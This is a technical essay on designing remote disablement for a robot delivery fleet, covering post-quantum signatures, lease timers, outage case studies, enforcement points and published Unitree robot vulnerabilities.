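The public evidence does not show whether Valsorda or Hurst is right, but someone choosing a key that must still be secure in 2042 doesn't need to know. The threat from quantum computers was already a reason to avoid both elliptic curves and RSA over that period, and there is now a second reason. Matishak and Martin report that a June executive order requires the most important US federal systems to use quantum-resistant signatures by 2031, when a robot sold in 2027 would be four years old.

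### Lattice signatures

The US standards body NIST has approved replacements, and the most widely recommended is ML-DSA. It relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, become extremely hard to solve in that many dimensions. ML-DSA uses structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that keeps the keys and signatures fairly small. Cryptographers have long worried that the pattern might help an attacker.

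On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical result on lattice cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, explains the result's scope. A structured lattice consists of *k* blocks, each of size *n*. For a fixed *k*, the new method takes a quantum computer roughly *n* to the power of log *n* steps, a number that grows much more slowly with *n* than researchers had expected.

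The speed-up appears only when *n* is enormous. ML-DSA fixes *n* at 256 and gains strength by adding blocks instead. At that size, the new attack is far slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves wholly impractical. CIRG estimates that the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against ML-DSA-44, the smallest version.

The official advice has not changed. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its standards, and the NSA still tells operators to move to them. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice result and do not affect the NIST standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises anyone already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a mistake during a rushed key change is the greater risk.

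That is good advice for a website, which can switch methods in a month if the news gets worse, but it is less reassuring for a key fixed in a chip until 2042. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, though it does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It also mentions a separate recent attack on structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers and is slightly faster than expected, again in theory. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic said its own results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

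Newer lattice methods with smaller signatures are riskier. HAWK, a candidate that NIST was reviewing, has signatures of about 555 bytes, which would suit a slow radio link. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens it. CyberScoop reported that the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so its keys would have to double in size, which removes much of its appeal.

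### Hash-based signatures

A hash function turns any message into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the message from that string. The security of hash-based signatures depends on little besides this difficulty. The other methods also hash the message before signing it, so a serious failure of the hash function would weaken them.

In the simplest version, the signer picks two secret random numbers for each bit of the message's hash and publishes the hashes of all those numbers. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published ones. But a set of secrets is safe for only one message. After two messages, an attacker who has both numbers from many of the pairs may be able to use them to forge a signature on a third.

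LMS and XMSS combine many one-time keys under a single public key, and the signer has to keep track of which ones have been used. If the operator's server fails and staff restore it from last night's backup, it will reuse every key it has used since then. Two offices signing from copies of the same key would also reuse one-time keys. The operator can give each office its own share of the one-time keys, or keep them all in a single hardware module that never exports them, but if that module is destroyed, the signing key is lost.

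SLH-DSA needs no such record. It has so many small keys, chosen almost at random for each message, that harmful reuse is extremely unlikely. The price is a much larger signature:

| Method | Depends on | Signature (bytes) | 222-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 64 | 1 |
| LMS, for about a million signatures | Hash functions | 1,772 | 8 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 2,420 | 11 |
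| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 4,627 | 21 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 7,856 | 36 |

The size of the SLH-DSA signature makes little difference on a mobile network. At one megabit per second, it takes 63 milliseconds to send, out of the 1.5 seconds the operator allowed for delivery.

Signature size matters a great deal on a long-range, low-power radio link, which the operator might keep as a backup. LoRaWAN, a common system of this type, carries at most 222 bytes per packet at some of its faster settings. Suppose each packet takes 0.4 seconds and the rules limit the transmitter to sending 1% of the time, as is common in Europe. The last ML-DSA-44 packet would go out after about 7 minutes and the last SLH-DSA packet after about 23. If 5% of packets are lost at random, the whole ML-DSA signature would arrive at the first attempt 57% of the time, and the SLH-DSA signature only 16%.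 Either would meet the 24-hour target for unreachable robots, but both would take far longer than five seconds.

A stop code suits the slow link better. The operator picks a secret 32-byte random number and stores only its hash in the robots of one group. To stop them, the operator broadcasts the number, and each robot hashes it and stops if the result matches the stored hash. The code fits in one packet, and a thief who reads a robot's memory finds only the hash. Each code works once and has no expiry time, so an attacker who blocks and records one could use it later to cause a false stop. After using a code, the operator should therefore send a signed message over the normal network to replace it.

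### A combination for the delivery fleet

The operator can use different signature schemes for different orders. ML-DSA-87 suits everyday stops over the mobile network, since CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. A release can require two signatures, one from ML-DSA and one from SLH-DSA, so that an attacker has to break both schemes, which rest on unrelated mathematics. Both signatures together take about a tenth of a second to send at one megabit per second. A maker that sells to the US military has fewer options because, according to Valsorda, the NSA's rules for national security systems allow only ML-DSA for general-purpose signatures.

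The robot also needs a way to change its cryptographic methods. The NSA calls this cryptographic agility, which *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) describes as the ability to swap algorithms quickly when someone finds a new weakness. Hurst suggests that buyers ask each supplier to demonstrate how to change the method a device uses to check its firmware. If the change requires a new circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

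The instruction to change signing methods must also be signed, with a method other than the one that has just failed. The operator could keep an SLH-DSA key offline for this purpose alone and permanently store its 32-byte public key in every robot. SLH-DSA signatures are large, but that hardly matters for a message the operator may send twice in 15 years.

Each robot must delete the old key once the new one works because, as Hurst points out about computers in general, a device that still trusts the old key remains exposed even if it also trusts the new one. Some robots will miss the change because they are in storage or have been stolen. An attacker who can forge ML-DSA signatures could still stop those robots, but could not release them without an SLH-DSA signature as well.

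## Making the robot stop when its link is cut

A signed stop command does nothing if it never arrives. An attacker can block it without breaking any cryptography by shielding the antenna, jamming the radio, or compromising the robot's computer so that it discards the message.

Designers can make the robot stop unless it regularly receives genuine messages. The operator can then disable it by no longer sending them, and an attacker who blocks the link only makes it stop sooner. To keep the robot running, the attacker has to forge a message, which is much harder than blocking one. However, ordinary network failures can also stop the robot.

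### Heartbeats

The operator's equipment sends the robot a signal, called a heartbeat, many times a minute or second. Each valid heartbeat resets a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches its limit, the robot makes a controlled stop. It can normally carry on when the heartbeats return, so losing the heartbeat pauses the robot but does not keep it disabled.

The time limit has to be long enough to tolerate lost packets. Suppose the robot should receive ten heartbeats a second and the radio loses 5% of them at random. With a limit of 300 milliseconds, which the Athena robot uses, three losses in a row would stop the robot, and this would happen about 100 times a day. Five losses in a row would happen about once in four days, and ten in a row almost never. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when a robot walks behind a building, so these runs would be more common in practice. But a longer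 limit lets the robot travel further after the link is cut. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot with a one-second limit travels 1.5 metres before it begins to stop.

Heartbeats suit a robot that a person steers remotely, because it becomes dangerous as soon as that person loses control. The delivery robots balance and avoid obstacles by themselves, so a few seconds without contact do little harm.

A heartbeat is also weak protection against a thief. Signing ten heartbeats a second with ML-DSA-44 would add about 194 kilobits per second of signatures for each robot. A message authentication code, a short check value that the sender and the robot both compute from a shared secret key, needs only about 16 bytes per message. But the robot has to store that key, so anyone who extracts it can generate heartbeats for that robot indefinitely.

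### Leases

A lease works on a scale of hours, so it can afford a full signature. For one of the delivery robots, a renewal might go like this:

1. A timer at the enforcement point picks a random number.
2. The main computer sends this number to the fleet server, along with the robot's identity.
3. The server checks that the robot is not on its list of robots to disable. It then signs a lease containing the identity, the random number and a length of 24 hours.
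4. The main computer passes the lease to the timer, which checks the signature and the number and restarts its countdown.
5. If the countdown runs out, the timer warns the main computer, allows ten seconds for the robot to sit down, and then cuts power to the motors and stores the "disabled" flag.

As with releases, the random number prevents replays. The main computer only relays messages, so an attacker who takes control of it can discard a lease but cannot forge one.

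To disable a robot, the operator adds it to the list and sends it a stop command. A robot that never receives the command stops when its lease runs out.

### A timer that the robot's software cannot reset

Many small computers already contain a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine if its software freezes and stops resetting the timer. Working software resets it periodically by writing a fixed value to it. An ordinary watchdog is useless against an attacker who controls the software, because the attacker can write the same value.

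In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019) replaced the fixed value with a signed ticket. Their "authenticated watchdog timer" is the main part of CIDER, a system for regaining control of hacked devices such as traffic lights. When a device starts up, protected code starts the timer with a set period, such as a day, and gives it the server's public key. Nothing can switch the timer off or change the key until the next reset. The device's software must obtain tickets from the server, each tied to a fresh random number and specifying how many seconds to add to the timer.

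If the tickets stop, the timer resets the device. The protected startup code then runs before any of the attacker's software can, and starts only software the server has approved. If the device has no approved software, the startup code arranges to download a clean copy.

Xu and colleagues built this on three circuit boards, ranging from a $15 board with a simple processor to a $240 board that runs Windows or Linux. The timer was a separate chip that cost less than $3 in bulk and connected to the main board by only two data wires and a reset wire. Its control logic took 200 lines of code, and checking signatures took another 3,600. This small size helps security because an attacker on the main board can do little except request a number from the timer or send it a ticket.

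Tickets added little overhead in the measurements. Fetching one took 0.64 seconds on average, and test programs ran only 0.28% to 0.64% slower even with a new ticket every minute. Startup took 0.27 seconds longer on the fastest board and 4.34 seconds longer on the slowest. A startup that also installed a tiny software patch took 16 to 30 seconds in all. These tests covered overhead and compatibility, while the argument that the timer is secure relies on analysis.

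In a robot, the timer would need a different connection. It should act on the motor drive or battery controller, after a short delay that lets the robot sit down. Resetting the robot's computer in mid-stride could make it fall, and afterwards it might get up and walk away. A maker would also want to replace the prototype's signature method, Ed25519, with a quantum-resistant one, which may need a larger chip.

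CIDER's design assumes that an attacker cannot block the link forever. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Symantec that under 1% of one common type of flooding attack lasted more than 24 hours in the third quarter of 2015. That figure doesn't apply to a thief, who can keep a robot in a shielded garage for a year. But CIDER needs the assumption only because it is meant to get devices working again, which may require a download. A stolen robot only has to stay stopped, so prolonged blocking helps the operator.

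*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) found weaknesses in both CIDER and a later version called Lazarus. Attackers could make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets. They could also use a flaw in the trusted software to disable a device and prevent its recovery. The first weakness hardly matters for a single stolen robot, because a thief who destroys the renewals only stops the robot. But malicious software that spread through the fleet could discard renewals and disable all 1,000 robots a day later without forging anything. Robots that miss renewals while still exchanging other messages with the server are an early warning of this, and the operator should investigate them within hours.

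### Measuring time without trusting the clock

A cheap quartz clock might gain or lose about 4 seconds a day (50 parts per million), which makes no difference to a 24-hour lease. Setting the clock back is far more serious, because a lease that ends at noon on Tuesday never expires if the clock returns to Monday every night. Robots often take the time from the network or from satellites, and an attacker may be able to forge either signal. Some clocks also return to a default date when their battery runs out.

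Xu and colleagues use a timer that counts down in seconds instead of relying on the date, so changing the date on the main computer has no effect on it. A robot can use the same kind of timer, but the countdown needs four precautions.

A captured computer could keep the robot running longer by delivering a lease late. Suppose it requests a lease one hour into the current one, keeps the reply, and delivers it to the timer just before the current 24 hours run out. If the new countdown begins on delivery, the robot can run until hour 48, which is 47 hours after the server last approved it. The timer should instead count the 24 hours from when it picked the random number, so that the robot stops at hour 25.

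Unused time can also build up if each renewal adds to what remains, as a ticket does in CIDER. If the delivery robots renewed every hour and each renewal added 24 hours, a robot would have 23 days left after one day. The server could prevent this by keeping count, but it is simpler for each lease to replace the time remaining.

The countdown must also survive a restart. In CIDER, a device can obtain a ticket in advance that lets it start up once without contacting the server, and the timer then begins a new period. With a one-day period, an attacker's software could keep running for almost two days after the server stopped issuing tickets, so Xu and colleagues suggest a shorter period. A robot could have a small separate battery that keeps the timer counting while staff change the main one. If the small battery fails too, the robot should need a new lease before it can move.

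Finally, the timer has to keep counting while the robot sleeps. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker can put a device into a low-power state that stops the timer. A thief could then spread 24 hours of walking over several weeks. The paper's system, Lazarus, runs the timer as software in a protected area of an inexpensive processor, which saves the cost of an extra chip. It also blocks the attacker's software from misusing the parts of the device that could interfere with the timer.

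### How long a lease should last

A lease lasts for time L, the robot renews it at intervals of r, and an outage lasts for time D. The outage might be a failure of the server that signs the leases, which would prevent every robot from renewing.

If each robot renews only when its lease expires, the time remaining across the fleet is spread evenly between zero and the lease length L. An outage of length D locks every robot with less than D remaining, which is a share D/L of the fleet. With 24-hour leases, a one-hour outage locks about 42 of 1,000 robots and a six-hour outage locks 250.

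If robots renew a lease of length L every r, each has at least L − r left when an outage begins, so no robot locks until the outage's duration D exceeds L − r. After that, the locked share of the fleet is (D − L + r)/r, which reaches 100% when D equals L. With 24-hour leases renewed every hour, a 23-hour outage locks no robots, a 23.5-hour outage locks half the fleet, and a 24-hour outage locks all of it.

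| Lease length | Renewal | Longest outage that locks no robot | Longest a robot can run with its link blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 5 minutes | 55 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | At expiry | None | 24 hours |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | Every hour | 6 days 23 hours | 7 days |

Frequent renewal uses little data. Even with the large ML-DSA-87 signature, renewing a lease every hour takes about 111 kilobytes a day, less than a single photograph. Frequent renewal protects the fleet from outages without giving a thief more time than the lease length, L. Choosing L is harder, because a longer lease keeps robots running through longer outages but also gives a thief more time.

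Early renewal delays a mass lockout but does not reduce the number of robots that lock. When robots renew at expiry, a server failure locks 50 of them, the operator's ceiling, after 72 minutes. When they renew hourly, the failure takes 23 hours and 3 minutes to lock 50, but the other 950 lock within the following hour.

The operator should therefore have a second server, in another building and with its own signing key, that can renew leases if the first one fails. A second key gives thieves one more thing to steal, but a renewal key is less dangerous than a key for stop commands because a thief could use it only to keep stolen robots running, not to stop any. The robots must also not treat a renewal as a release, or the thief could restart robots that the operator has already disabled.

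### An outage at a breathalyser company

Intoxalock makes devices that prevent a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Courts and licensing authorities require them after drink-driving offences. A service centre must recalibrate each device periodically, or the car will not start. Each calibration therefore works as a lease, except that the driver must renew it in person.

On 14 March 2026 Intoxalock suffered a cyberattack and paused some of its systems as a precaution, according to the news site CT Mirror. Calibrations stopped, and drivers who were due for one could not start their cars. Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* reports that the company serves about 150,000 drivers in 46 states and that the service was down for eight days. An auto shop in Maine had a car park full of immobilised cars for at least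 a week.

A week into the outage, Intoxalock estimated that 7 to 10% of its customers would have needed a calibration since it began. In Connecticut, where it has about 6,000 customers, that would be 420 to 600 people. Some drivers there must calibrate every 25 to 30 days. If all of them did, the share due in a week would be 7/30 to 7/25, or 23 to 28%, about three times the company's estimate. The company's estimate implies a typical interval of 70 to 100 days. This is plausible, because Particle.news' *Intoxalock Cyberattack Disrupts Ignition Interlock Devices Across 45 States* gives a range of 30 to 120 days, but confirming it would require knowing how many drivers are on each interval.

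On 18 March the company gave its service centres a way to extend a calibration by 10 days. This was longer than the whole outage, so an automatic extension on the first day would have kept every affected driver on the road. If due dates were spread evenly, about half of the drivers whose calibrations fell due during the outage missed them before the extension existed, and then had to get a car that wouldn't start to a service centre. Intoxalock (2026) promised to cover costs resulting directly from the outage, but not the calibration that each driver still needed afterwards.

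The company could not offer the extension to drivers in Michigan and Washington because each state regulates these devices separately, according to Breached.Company (2026). An operator whose robots work under a licence or an insurance policy should find out in advance who has to approve an extension.

A spokeswoman told Gadget Review that the devices had been "fully operational" throughout. This was true in a narrow sense, because the devices are designed to block the ignition when their calibration lapses. A robot operator could cause the same trouble by shutting down a server it suspects an attacker has entered. That may be the right decision, but every robot in the fleet will then stop unless the server is restored before the robot's timer runs out.

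### Porsches that lost contact

In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities became undriveable. Their engines shut down suddenly or received no fuel, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars*. The trouble came from the Vehicle Tracking System, an anti-theft module with a satellite link. The Independent's *Hundreds of cars suddenly stop working across Russia* explains that the system, which Porsche fitted to models built after 2013, immobilises the engine if it loses the satellite connection.

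Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, saw requests for help surge from 28 November. Its service director said that any Porsche could lock, whatever the model (Paganini, 2025, *Porsche outage in Russia serves as a reminder of the risks*). The cause remained unknown. A Rolf representative suggested that someone might have locked the cars deliberately, but no evidence of this has emerged. Porsche said that the cars had a country-specific version of the system, for which it was not responsible, and that other markets were unaffected (heise online, *Porsche in Russia*).

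The cars were not hard to restart. Rolf reset and removed the modules, and some owners got their cars running by disabling the module or disconnecting the battery. The lock had stopped hundreds of legitimate owners, but a thief with a workshop could presumably have bypassed it the same way.

A similar lockout had already happened without any loss of satellite contact. Porsche's *Various Vehicles with 3G VTS* (2022), a bulletin for American workshops, describes cars that would not start because the tracking module itself had failed. The approved repair set the immobiliser to ignore the module so that the technician could remove it without fitting another, though the technician had to log in to a Porsche system to do this.

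A robot's motor drive should supply current only while it receives a valid signal from the lease timer. If a thief removes the timer, the robot cannot move. A broken timer also causes a false stop, so the timer must be reliable and the operator needs spares.

### Closed, open or in stages

The Russian Porsches failed closed. According to heise online, some Mercedes cars in Russia had similar problems but remained usable. Failing closed is the better choice when a long loss of contact most likely means theft and stopping the machine hurts nobody. It is a poor choice for a robot searching a flooded town, where the mobile network may be down for days and people may die if the robot stops.

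An operator who wants neither extreme can allow only some functions to continue. Xu and colleagues give the example of a lift controller that loses its server. It could start a "safe mode", which keeps the lift running but leaves the network connection off, so that nobody can attack it from outside.

*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* applies a similar idea in a design that first checks whether a network fault or an attack on the device caused the disruption, and can then run a minimal program until the trouble ends. Under network attack, availability rose from 1.66% with Lazarus to 99.95% with this design. The higher figure counts time in the minimal program as available, so the devices kept running but did not necessarily do their full job.

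The delivery robots could slow down in stages:

| Time since last renewal | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | Works normally |
| 2 to 6 hours | Finishes its delivery and walks to the depot |
| 6 to 24 hours | Sits with its motors unpowered, and resumes if its lease is renewed |
| 24 hours | Enters the stopped state, which only a signed release can end |

Most robots with a broken radio would reach the depot during the second stage and renew over the depot's wired connection. A thief would keep a stolen robot from returning, but the timer would cut its motor power after 6 hours instead of 24. The pause after 6 hours may also help satisfy the EU's rule on supervision, though a regulator might want it sooner.

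If the server failed, all 1,000 robots would start heading home after one to two hours and sit down after five to six. They would resume by themselves when the server came back, so nobody would have to collect or release them. But at $200 a day per robot, six idle hours would cost the operator $50,000. Losing a hosted model need not start this sequence, because the operator can still reach the robots and renew their leases.

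A captured main computer would ignore an instruction to walk home, so only the timer can enforce a stage against whoever has captured it. On a wheeled robot, the motor drive could also enforce a lower speed. A legged robot may need full force at any moment to regain its balance, so limiting the motor current could make it fall.

The server can also reduce the risk from one robot by giving it shorter leases, as Xu and colleagues suggest for devices whose software the server no longer approves. The server has to do this early, because a captured robot that already holds a 24-hour lease can discard a shorter one and keep running until the 24-hour lease expires.

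### Emergency extensions and how people might abuse them

If both renewal servers fail, the operator can keep the fleet from locking by sending an emergency extension, a signed message that gives the robots another 24 hours. The operator should prepare for this in advance, because Intoxalock took four days to arrange an extension and the delivery fleet would have less than a day.

The key that signs extensions should be kept offline and separate from the renewal keys, because someone may have caused the emergency by capturing the renewal servers. Staff can deliver the signed extensions at the depots, where most of the robots will already have gone. The robots should not carry spare extensions for use when they lose contact, because stolen robots would have them too.

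A robot whose link is completely blocked gains nothing from an emergency extension because it never receives the message. A robot that still exchanges messages could benefit wrongly, for example if its owner has tampered with it or if nobody has yet reported it stolen. A criminal group with several such robots might attack the renewal servers to provoke an extension. The extension message should therefore list the robots it does not apply to, which requires keeping an up-to-date copy of the disablement list away from the renewal servers.

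Two other limits would contain most of the damage. Each robot should accept only one extension between ordinary renewals, so that nobody can chain them. Two officers should also have to approve each extension, as they do for a release. Intoxalock let its service centres grant extensions, which was convenient for drivers but gave many more people the power to keep a device working. If service centres could do the same for robots, a thief could try to bribe any of those people to keep a robot worth thousands of dollars working.

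An honest operator can also weaken the lock by granting extensions every time the server has trouble. If that happens once a month, thieves will learn to expect it, and the 24-hour limit will often become 48 hours. It would be better to spend money on a more reliable server.

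## Keeping the lock working when an attacker holds the robot

A lease timer can disable a robot only while the timer controls the motors. A thief with a robot in a garage can open the case, connect tools to the circuit boards and swap parts, and may have months to do it. How long the lock lasts depends mainly on which component enforces it and how hard that component is to alter or replace.

### Five places to put the lock

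| Enforcement point | What an attacker must replace or alter | What repair costs the honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| App | The app, or nothing if another program can send the same commands | Nothing beyond reinstalling the app |
| Operating system | One program on the main computer | An hour or so to reload the software |
| Boot code | The startup check, or the whole main computer | A new computer that somebody with authority must approve |
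| Motor drive | Every drive, or the signal that enables them | A new drive, plus a step to register it with the robot |
| Battery controller | The controller, or the whole battery | Registration of every new battery, and batteries wear out |

A lock in the app gives little protection because the app runs on the customer's own phone. Some robots also accept too much from the app without checking it. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a flaw in Unitree's four-legged Go2, which ran scripts stored on the phone without checking whether anyone had changed them. Someone who changed a script could take full control of the robot. Unitree sent out a patch in February 2026.

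A lock in the operating system is a program that stops passing on commands when the "disabled" flag is set. An attacker with administrator control of the main computer can delete it. Boot code runs before the operating system, so a lock there is harder to remove. But neither lock stops a thief from unplugging the main computer and connecting a different one to the motors.

A lock in the motor drives keeps working even if an attacker replaces the robot's computer, because any computer has to control the motors through the drives. A thief who removes a drive must fit another that suits the motor, since a motor in a robot's leg needs current that changes with the motor's position many times a second. A four-legged robot usually has 12 of these motors, three in each leg.

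The battery controller can cut power to every motor and computer with one switch. If the battery is sealed inside the body, this may be the strongest of the five places for the lock. But a battery is easier to imitate than a drive, since the robot needs only the right voltage and enough current. Staff swap the delivery robots' batteries, so a thief could get around a lock in the battery controller by buying another battery.

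### Software locks on Unitree's robots

Most of the public evidence concerns robots from one Chinese manufacturer, Unitree. Researchers study these robots mainly because they are affordable, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), so the number of published flaws does not show that other makers' robots are more secure.

The closest thing to a test of remote disablement against a determined owner is an attack on Unitree's G1 humanoid. Unitree blocks some movements on the consumer version, the G1 AIR, using programs it scrambled to make them hard to read. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the 39C3 hacker conference in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported that they had unscrambled these programs and had found and altered the checks that determine which movements are allowed. The robot then performed the blocked movements. The same method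 could presumably bypass a "disabled" flag enforced by the same software.

The UniPwn exploit, which Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published in September 2025, affected two four-legged and two humanoid Unitree models. The robots shared the same keys for protecting Bluetooth setup messages and did not check the Wi-Fi details in those messages for commands. Anyone nearby who had the keys could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others in range. Makris warned that an attacker could also block new firmware, which would prevent an operator from restoring the lock with an update. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon.

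The flaws that Laflamme published in August 2026 are called UniBLEed, according to *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026). One attack route went through Bluetooth and Unitree's cloud service. A second needed only a connection to the robot's own network, where one service accepted commands without a login. Any program on the robot could also read a file containing a secret key, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026).

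Unitree's July ownership check blocked the attack that Laflamme had demonstrated, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) noted that anyone whose account was bound to the robot could still use the route. The check therefore doesn't stop an owner who wants to remove a lock. When the article appeared on 28 August, before Unitree's September firmware, nobody had confirmed a version that closed either route.

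*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the work took one researcher about three months. If a skilled researcher costs $200,000 a year, that is $50,000. A criminal group that gained $4,500 from unlocking each stolen delivery robot would profit from the 12th robot onwards. AI tools may lower the cost further. *AI enthusiast mods BIOS with Claude Code* (Tyson, 2026) reports that a laptop owner used Anthropic's coding tool to get past the firmware's signature checks and unlock 55 hidden settings.

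### Checking the software at startup

Secure boot, the chain of signature checks at startup, can stop these attackers' changes from surviving a restart, but it would not have kept the attackers out, because they broke in while the robot was running. When the robot restarts, an altered program fails its check, and the robot can refuse to run it or restore a clean copy. This works only if the checks cover every program and settings file that could turn the lock off, including files the robot writes itself.

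The check must also be correct, and several recent flaws show how it can fail. Espressif, which makes inexpensive chips of the kind that might run a lease timer, warned in its *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (June 2026) that four of its chip models might accept an invalid signature. The permanent code in these chips did not check that the numbers in the signature were within the valid range. An attacker who could replace the firmware in the chip's memory could then run any code.

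Caliptra, an open-source security-chip design, computes a hash of the code that a chip starts and can send a signed report of that hash, so that a distant server can tell what the machine is running. According to OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026), versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 did not check during an update that the new firmware was in the approved area of memory. An attacker who already controlled a neighbouring processor could change the firmware after Caliptra had verified it but before it was loaded. The signed report would still contain the hash of the original firmware, so the server would not detect the change.

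Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found a Caliptra flaw, and this is probably the same one, although OSV's record does not credit anyone. The developers have corrected the design, but manufacturers build the affected code permanently into the chip, so a correction normally helps only chips made afterwards. NVIDIA's researchers found another Caliptra flaw, listed in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026). The software mishandled the result of a check, so an update could skip verification.

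An audit might not have caught these mistakes. NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023, before version 2.1 existed. Such mistakes also rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for, as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out.

A flaw in boot code can go unnoticed for years. AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found one dating from April 2008 in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Google's engineers used it to start an unsigned operating system with secure boot enabled, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). Only machines that boot over a network are exposed, and a robot has little reason to boot that way. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns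 that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

### Blocking old software

An old version of the robot's software still carries the maker's valid signature, so secure boot accepts it. If that version has a known flaw, an attacker can install it and use the flaw. Laflamme and a colleague did something like this with their Go2 in October 2025, when they used tools from a community of Unitree owners to load version 1.1.7, which was still vulnerable to UniPwn. Within a week, Unitree asked them to test version 1.1.11.

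Rollback protection prevents this by giving each release a security version number. The chip stores the lowest number it will accept. To stop an attacker from lowering this minimum, the chip records it in fuses, tiny links that it can burn but not restore. If each increase burns one fuse, a chip with 64 of them can raise the minimum about four times a year for 15 years. That is enough if the maker raises the minimum only for serious flaws.

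The maker has to time each increase in the minimum software version carefully. Until the increase, the old software still runs, so a patch alone does not protect a robot from a thief. After it, nobody can return to the old version, even if the new one makes the robot limp. The delivery operator could try a release on 50 robots for two weeks before raising the minimum across the fleet. A robot stolen before the increase and kept offline will never receive it.

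### Keeping keys in a chip

A secure chip stores a secret key and uses it internally, for example to sign a reply, so the key never leaves the chip. An attacker who takes over the main computer can request signatures from the chip but cannot copy the key to another machine. The chip in the delivery robots should therefore do more than answer requests: it should check the leases and releases itself and control whether the motors may run.

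*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of the G1, which had no such protection. Opening the chest gave direct access to the main circuit board, and several important chips had neither tamper-evident packaging nor a security module. Public information about the main processor also suggested gaps in its secure boot. Mayoral-Vilches still judged the G1's security to be probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far.

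The G1's encrypted settings files show why each robot needs its own keys. The files had two layers of encryption. The outer layer used the same key on every G1, so a thief who extracted it from one robot could decrypt that layer on all of them. The analysis recovered this key in less than 0.02 seconds. It did not break the inner layer, which depended on serial numbers and other details of the individual robot.

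In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs a secure chip for an instant, for example through its power supply, to try to make it skip a step or get a comparison wrong. If that step is the signature check, the chip may accept a forgery. Mayoral-Vilches lists this as a possibility for the G1 but did not test it. Designers can make the attack slower and less reliable by having the chip repeat important checks at unpredictable moments and shut down if its voltage looks wrong. The attacker must also have the robot on a bench and repeat the work for each robot.

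### Detecting intrusion

A tamper-detecting mesh is a layer of very fine wires around the chip. Cutting or drilling through it breaks a wire, which makes the chip erase its keys. The mesh needs its own small battery, because otherwise a thief could cut the power first. The chip should also lose its keys if that battery runs down. This keeps a stolen robot locked, but a robot left in storage for years will need new keys.

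A mesh around a timer module the size of a matchbox is more practical than one around the whole body. A whole-body mesh would be a mistake on a delivery robot, which falls over, gets kicked and needs repairs, because each false alarm would erase the keys and cause a stop that no message could undo.

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, gives buyers a way to compare physical protection:

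| Level | Physical protection | Value against a thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial parts | Almost none |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Little, because a thief doesn't mind leaving marks |
| 3 | A strong case that erases the keys when someone opens its cover | Good, unless the thief can get in another way |
| 4 | Detection on all sides, plus protection against faults | Very good, at a price few robots would justify |

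Level 2 is more useful for a leased robot, because the operator can inspect the robot when it comes back. Level 3 seems a reasonable target for the delivery fleet's timer. But the rating covers only the module, so even a Level 4 timer offers little protection if it enables the motors by putting a steady voltage on a wire. A thief can supply the same voltage from a battery.

### Pairing the parts

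Pairing the timer with the motor drives stops an attacker from enabling the motors by wiring in a steady voltage or replaying a recorded permission. During manufacture, the timer and drives receive a secret key unique to that robot. Each drive generates a random number when it powers up, and the timer must use that number and the key to compute a check value for every permission it sends. Surve and colleagues similarly recommend that every connection between subsystems in a humanoid enforce which of them may communicate and what they may send.

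Pairing also makes stolen parts harder to use in another robot, so it may reduce theft for parts. But a thief can still replace all the paired parts, for example with a complete set of timer and drives from a wrecked robot that the operator never disabled. The operator should therefore stop renewing leases for robots it has scrapped.

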